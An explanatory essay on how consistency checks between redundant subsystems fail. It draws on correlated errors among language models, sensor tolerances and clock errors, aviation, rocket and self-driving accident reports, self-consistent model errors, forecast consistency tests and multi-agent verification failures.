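N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models make extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. But language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

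| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

These figures measure how often comparing two models' answers would miss the error when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. On Helm, the comparison would miss, on average, 60% of the cases where both are wrong. On yes/no questions it would miss all of them, because there is only one wrong answer.

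Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. On the HuggingFace questions, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing a base architecture with about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after allowing for these factors. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong.

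A second model that judges the first one's answers has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted shared mistakes as correct. For the shop, a second language model is a poor check on the agent's summary. The payment provider's record is a better check because it comes from the transaction itself, not from a model's reading of the conversation.

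### Clocks and tolerances

Exact equality is a reasonable constraint for order totals, but two sensors never measure exactly the same position. The checker therefore needs a tolerance, and a larger tolerance hides more real conflicts. Suppose a camera and a lidar each measure the distance to a truck with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The table shows how often the check raises a false alarm when both sensors work normally, and how often it misses an additional 2-metre error in one of them.

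| Tolerance | False alarms per comparison | 2-metre errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 15.7% | 8% |
| 2 metres | 0.5% | 50% |
| 2.5 metres | 0.04% | 76% |

At ten comparisons a second, the smallest tolerance causes more than one false alarm every second, while the largest causes about one every four minutes.

Waiting before acting on a mismatch is another way to reduce false alarms. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's control system for slats and flaps, which runs two programs on separate processors that are not synchronised. A difference above a threshold disconnects the system only after a preset delay, so a brief mismatch does not disconnect it. But a real fault also continues for the length of the delay.

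Clock errors look like measurement errors. If the car approaches the truck at 20 m/s and the camera's clock is 50 milliseconds off, the two sensors appear to disagree by a metre even if both measure perfectly. Before comparing obstacles from successive moments, Antonante and colleagues move each obstacle by the distance it should have travelled. If a sensor does not supply the speed, they use an average for that kind of obstacle and adjust the tolerance to allow for the uncertainty. This correction still depends on accurate timestamps.

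In the example of the three logs, a slow clock could produce the whole contradiction. If the payment, shipping and refund all happened within a few seconds, the shop might allow each log a two-second error in the order of events. The three allowances add up around the loop, so a real contradiction of up to six seconds would pass the check. Distance tolerances also add up. If the camera is within 2.5 metres of the lidar and the lidar within 2.5 metres of the radar, the camera and the radar can still be almost 5 metres apart.

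Tolerances can even create faults. In an earlier experiment with the missile problem, correct programs seemed to disagree because they had rounded their results differently. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their programmers a function that compares numbers with limited precision. Four programmers used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles. Because the cosine hardly changes near zero, a tolerant comparison may treat clearly different angles as equal. For example, angles of 0 and 0.01 radians have cosines of 1 and 0.99995.

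## When have consistency checks between subsystems failed?

Accident reports are a good source on failed consistency checks, because investigators reconstruct what each subsystem reported and what the system did next. Four of the six incidents below happened to aircraft and rockets whose control software had no learned components. They are relevant because the monitoring had the same structure, with several sources reporting on the same thing and a program selecting which to use. The other two involved self-driving cars, which used learned components to recognise objects.

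| Incident | Learned components | How the check failed |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air flight 610 (2018) | No | The control software used one sensor and ignored the other |
| XL Airways Germany flight 888T (2008) | No | Two wrong sensors outvoted the correct one |
| Ariane 5 flight 501 (1996) | No | The backup had the same fault as the main unit |
| Qantas flight 72 (2008) | No | The filter accepted a false value that arrived at the wrong moment |
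| Uber test car, Tempe (2018) | Yes | The car discarded an object's history whenever its label changed |
| Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco (2023) | Yes | The car chose its response from a wrong diagnosis |

### A comparison that never reached the controls

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle. Its MCAS software pushes the nose down when the angle seems too large, but the original version used only one sensor at a time.

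On 29 October 2018, that sensor read far too high on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors, one of which, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), was the reliance on a single sensor.

The aircraft was also supposed to compare the two sensors and show the pilots an "AOA DISAGREE" message if their readings differed. On most MAX aircraft, including this one, the message could not appear because the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that without the message, nobody could document the miscalibrated sensor.

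MCAS could have done nothing whenever the two sensors disagreed, even without identifying which one was wrong. Boeing later changed it to work this way. Repairing only the message would have helped less, because MCAS would still have acted on the false reading. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, Boeing thought one sensor was enough because it made incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction.

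### A wrong majority

The Airbus A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, so it can outvote one that fails. On 27 November 2008, two failed in the same way on an A320 during a flight to check its systems before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand.

*Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) describes the investigation for the BEA, the French air-accident authority. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the cruise, locking both at identical values, while the third kept working.

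Suppose two of the three sensors froze at 3 degrees. While the true angle stayed near 3 degrees, all three readings would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the fault. If the aircraft then slowed until the true angle was 14 degrees, the readings would be 3, 3 and 14. Both the majority and the median would be 3, so the correct sensor would look like the faulty one.

At about 4,000 feet, the crew decided to test the system that prevents a stall. They reduced speed and waited for it to act, but the frozen sensors had disabled it. The stall warning did sound, which showed that the third sensor was working. The captain added thrust, but the automatic trim had already moved the tail to its full nose-up position and then stopped working. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, and he lost control. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* records that all seven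 people on board died.

Larger Airbus models had the same weakness. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011) explains that if two of the three values on an A330 or A340 were wrong by similar amounts at the same time, the computers would reject the correct value and average the other two. Airbus knew this but considered such a double failure "extremely improbable".

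That judgment is reasonable only if the sensors fail independently, but one badly done rinse can wet several at once. An attacker can also make several sensors give false readings at the same time, and comparing them won't detect the attack if those readings agree.

Covering the sensors would have prevented the accident. A check against a different kind of measurement might have caught the fault in flight. When an aircraft slows in level flight, its angle of attack has to rise, so a sensor whose reading stays constant is suspect, even if a second sensor agrees with it.

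### Two copies of one fault

Ariane 5, a European rocket, carried two units that measured its orientation and movement. If the active unit failed, the main computer was to switch to the backup, which had identical hardware and software. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both units failed within moments of each other. Lions, Lübeck and colleagues (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the official inquiry, give this sequence:

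1. Each unit ran a program that aligned it before launch. The results meant nothing after lift-off, but the program kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, because an earlier rocket, Ariane 4, had needed this.
2. The program converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be at most 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity faster than Ariane 4, so the value was too large and the conversion failed.
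3. The specification required a unit to shut down after any error of this kind. The backup did so first, and the active unit followed one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later.
4. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. It swung the nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

Shutting down a unit makes sense if its hardware has failed at random, because the other one is probably fine. Here the hardware in both units was working, and the same line of code stopped them. Comparing their outputs would not have helped, since they would have agreed until they failed.

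ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* begins by advising that the alignment program be switched off right after lift-off. It also advises against allowing any sensor to stop sending its best estimate.

Lions and colleagues also found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran one, because the unit's specification did not include the new rocket's trajectory. A solver would have had the same problem if its assumptions had come from Ariane 4's flights, because it could have proved that the value always fits into 16 bits. The engineers had reviewed seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the one that later overflowed unprotected because they believed it was physically limited or had a large margin.

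### Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, one of the three air-data units began to send brief false values while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. A system with three units should be able to handle a fault in one of them, but two minutes later the flight control computers pushed the nose down so sharply that almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted at least 119 injured people, 12 of them seriously injured.

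The computers compared the angle of attack from all three units, and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If one of these two differed clearly from the median, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they stopped using that unit. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation:

| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
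|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike begins | False value | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| First spike ends, after less than a second | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Hold ends after 1.2 seconds, during a second spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° (average) |

Neither spike lasted long enough for the computers to reject the unit. When the hold ended, the computers treated the next values as valid and averaged them without another comparison. An angle of 26 degrees would mean a stall, so the computers pushed the nose down. For almost two seconds, the captain's controls had no effect.

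A second check did detect a discrepancy. Each flight control computer has two channels that check each other, and because they read the sensors at slightly different times, they calculated different elevator positions. The system therefore transferred control of the elevators to another computer. But that computer used the same algorithm, and less than three minutes later it also pushed the nose down.

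The air-data unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. It sent the results marked as valid, because its built-in tests did not cover this fault.

Comparing the three units again at the end of the hold would have stopped the false value, because unit 1 still differed from the others by almost 50 degrees. The original engineers' reviews, safety assessment and simulations did not find the flaw. It caused a dive only once in over 28 million flight hours, so ordinary testing had little chance of finding it. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

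Solvers are good at finding this kind of flaw. The rule would be that one faulty unit can never shift the computed angle by more than a few degrees. The solver would treat the spike times as unknowns and search for a violation, and two spikes 1.2 seconds apart are a very short counterexample. But someone would first have had to allow for repeated spikes in the model, and the designers had not fully considered them, according to the ATSB.

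### Changing labels and late braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had radar, cameras and a lidar, and its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what the software made of her:

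| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
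| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Every time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore treated the object as new each time and never detected that the object, a woman, was crossing the road. It also never labelled her a pedestrian, because the design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The labels contradicted one another, since a vehicle does not turn into a bicycle, but the positions were consistent and were enough to show something moving towards the car's lane. Slowing down was the right response to either a vehicle or a bicycle, so the car did not need to classify the object first.

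The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, but then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and in that case the system was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gradually.

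Removing the delay alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. The system missed more of its chance to slow the car in the four seconds before the delay. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres away. Braking immediately at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 mph, but the design also limited how quickly braking could build up. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

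According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, after the crash Uber removed the delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking builds up, and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the revised software and reported that it recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and the revised software also contained other changes.

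The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, which could have served as an independent check but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and partly because the brakes had no rule for what to do if both systems sent commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which command takes priority.

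The NTSB named the human operator's failure to monitor the road, not the software, as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone. The agency found that Uber's poor safety management contributed, including its lack of measures against the inattention that automation tends to cause. As with MCAS, the design relied on a person to catch what the software missed, but the software did not alert her when the one-second delay began.

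### A wrong diagnosis after a collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then moved forward again with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the taxi correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact. It lost track of her afterwards. Most of her body was out of the lidar's view, and the taxi mistook the frontal impact for a side collision (Carrier Management, 2024).

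GM's Cruise robotaxi was programmed to pull over after a side collision, which is sensible if another car has scraped its door. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi reached 7.7 mph while dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. It had also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, which made pulling over even less necessary.

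A consistency check over time could have compared three statements: a person was directly in front of the car, the car then hit something, and now nobody is in view. There are only a few explanations for her disappearance. She may be under the car, she may be lying somewhere the sensors can't see, or the original detection may have been wrong. Staying still is acceptable in all three cases, while pulling over is safe only in some of them. A rule against moving until someone had ruled out the worst case would have been enough, even if the car couldn't determine which explanation was correct.

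A drawback of such a rule is that some taxis would block traffic after a harmless bump while they waited for help. Cruise recalled its software that November. The company said, in a description quoted by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that the collision detection system could make a car try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

### Errors that repeat

Accident reports show how a check fails, but they can't show how often. For language models, researchers can measure this.

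A common check on a language model is to ask it the same question several times. If the answers vary, the model is probably guessing. This check misses what Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They found that as models got larger, errors that varied between attempts became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased.

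The check therefore becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose a small model gets 20% of questions wrong, with answers that vary between attempts on 15% and the same wrong answer every time on 5%. Repeating the questions can expose the varying errors, which are three quarters of the total. If a larger model has varying errors on only 3% of questions but still has constant errors on 5%, its error rate falls to 8%, and repetition can expose only three eighths of its errors. Someone who sees ten identical answers from the larger model may trust them more, although its errors are more likely to repeat.

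All four types of detection method that Tan and colleagues tested struggled with these errors. A detector that also used a second model's internal signals did better, because different models often repeat different mistakes. However, Kim and colleagues measured high rates of wrong answers shared between models.

### Forecasts that contradict one another

We can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another before we know the outcomes. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that GPT-4 forecast sports records that worsened in some years and improved in others. A record can only improve or stay the same, so some of those forecasts had to be wrong. They also found that a strong chess engine gave equivalent positions different values.

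*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures such contradictions by the profit a trader could be certain of making from them. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a refund arrives by Friday and a 60% chance that it doesn't. By those forecasts, a bet that pays a dollar if the refund arrives by Friday is worth 60 cents, and so is a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A trader who sells the model both bets at those prices collects $1.20 and pays out exactly one dollar whatever happens, for a certain profit of 20 cents.

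Models that did better on these tests also tended to make forecasts that turned out to be more accurate. The tests are therefore useful for comparing models before outcomes are known, but passing them does not make a particular forecast trustworthy. A model that gives a 90% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of non-arrival passes the refund test perfectly, as does a model that wrongly reverses the two numbers.

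Adding more related questions makes it harder for a model to pass a consistency check by accident. For example, the chance that a shop's refund arrives by Friday can't be higher than the chance that it arrives by the following Monday. But a model can pass every such check if its forecasts are all based on the same mistaken assumption. If it assumes that the shop pays refunds within a day, when the shop takes a week, its forecasts will be consistent with each other but most of them will be wrong.

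### Agents that approve one another's work

Some systems divide a task among several language-model agents and have one of them check the result. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines records of such systems at work and identifies 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and faulty verification. In the last group, the checking agent may be missing, stop too early, or check the wrong thing.

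In one example, a team of agents had to write a chess program. The checking agent tested whether the code compiled, but did not run the program or compare it with the rules of chess, so the team could approve a program that did not play chess correctly. A consistency checker would have found no contradiction, because every agent reported that the work was finished.

A checking agent that reads only the other agents' reports has the same problem as the A320's computers with two frozen sensors, because the reports agree and the evidence that they are wrong lies outside them. For the chess program, a test could easily get that evidence by starting a game, trying to move a rook diagonally, and checking whether the program rejects the move.
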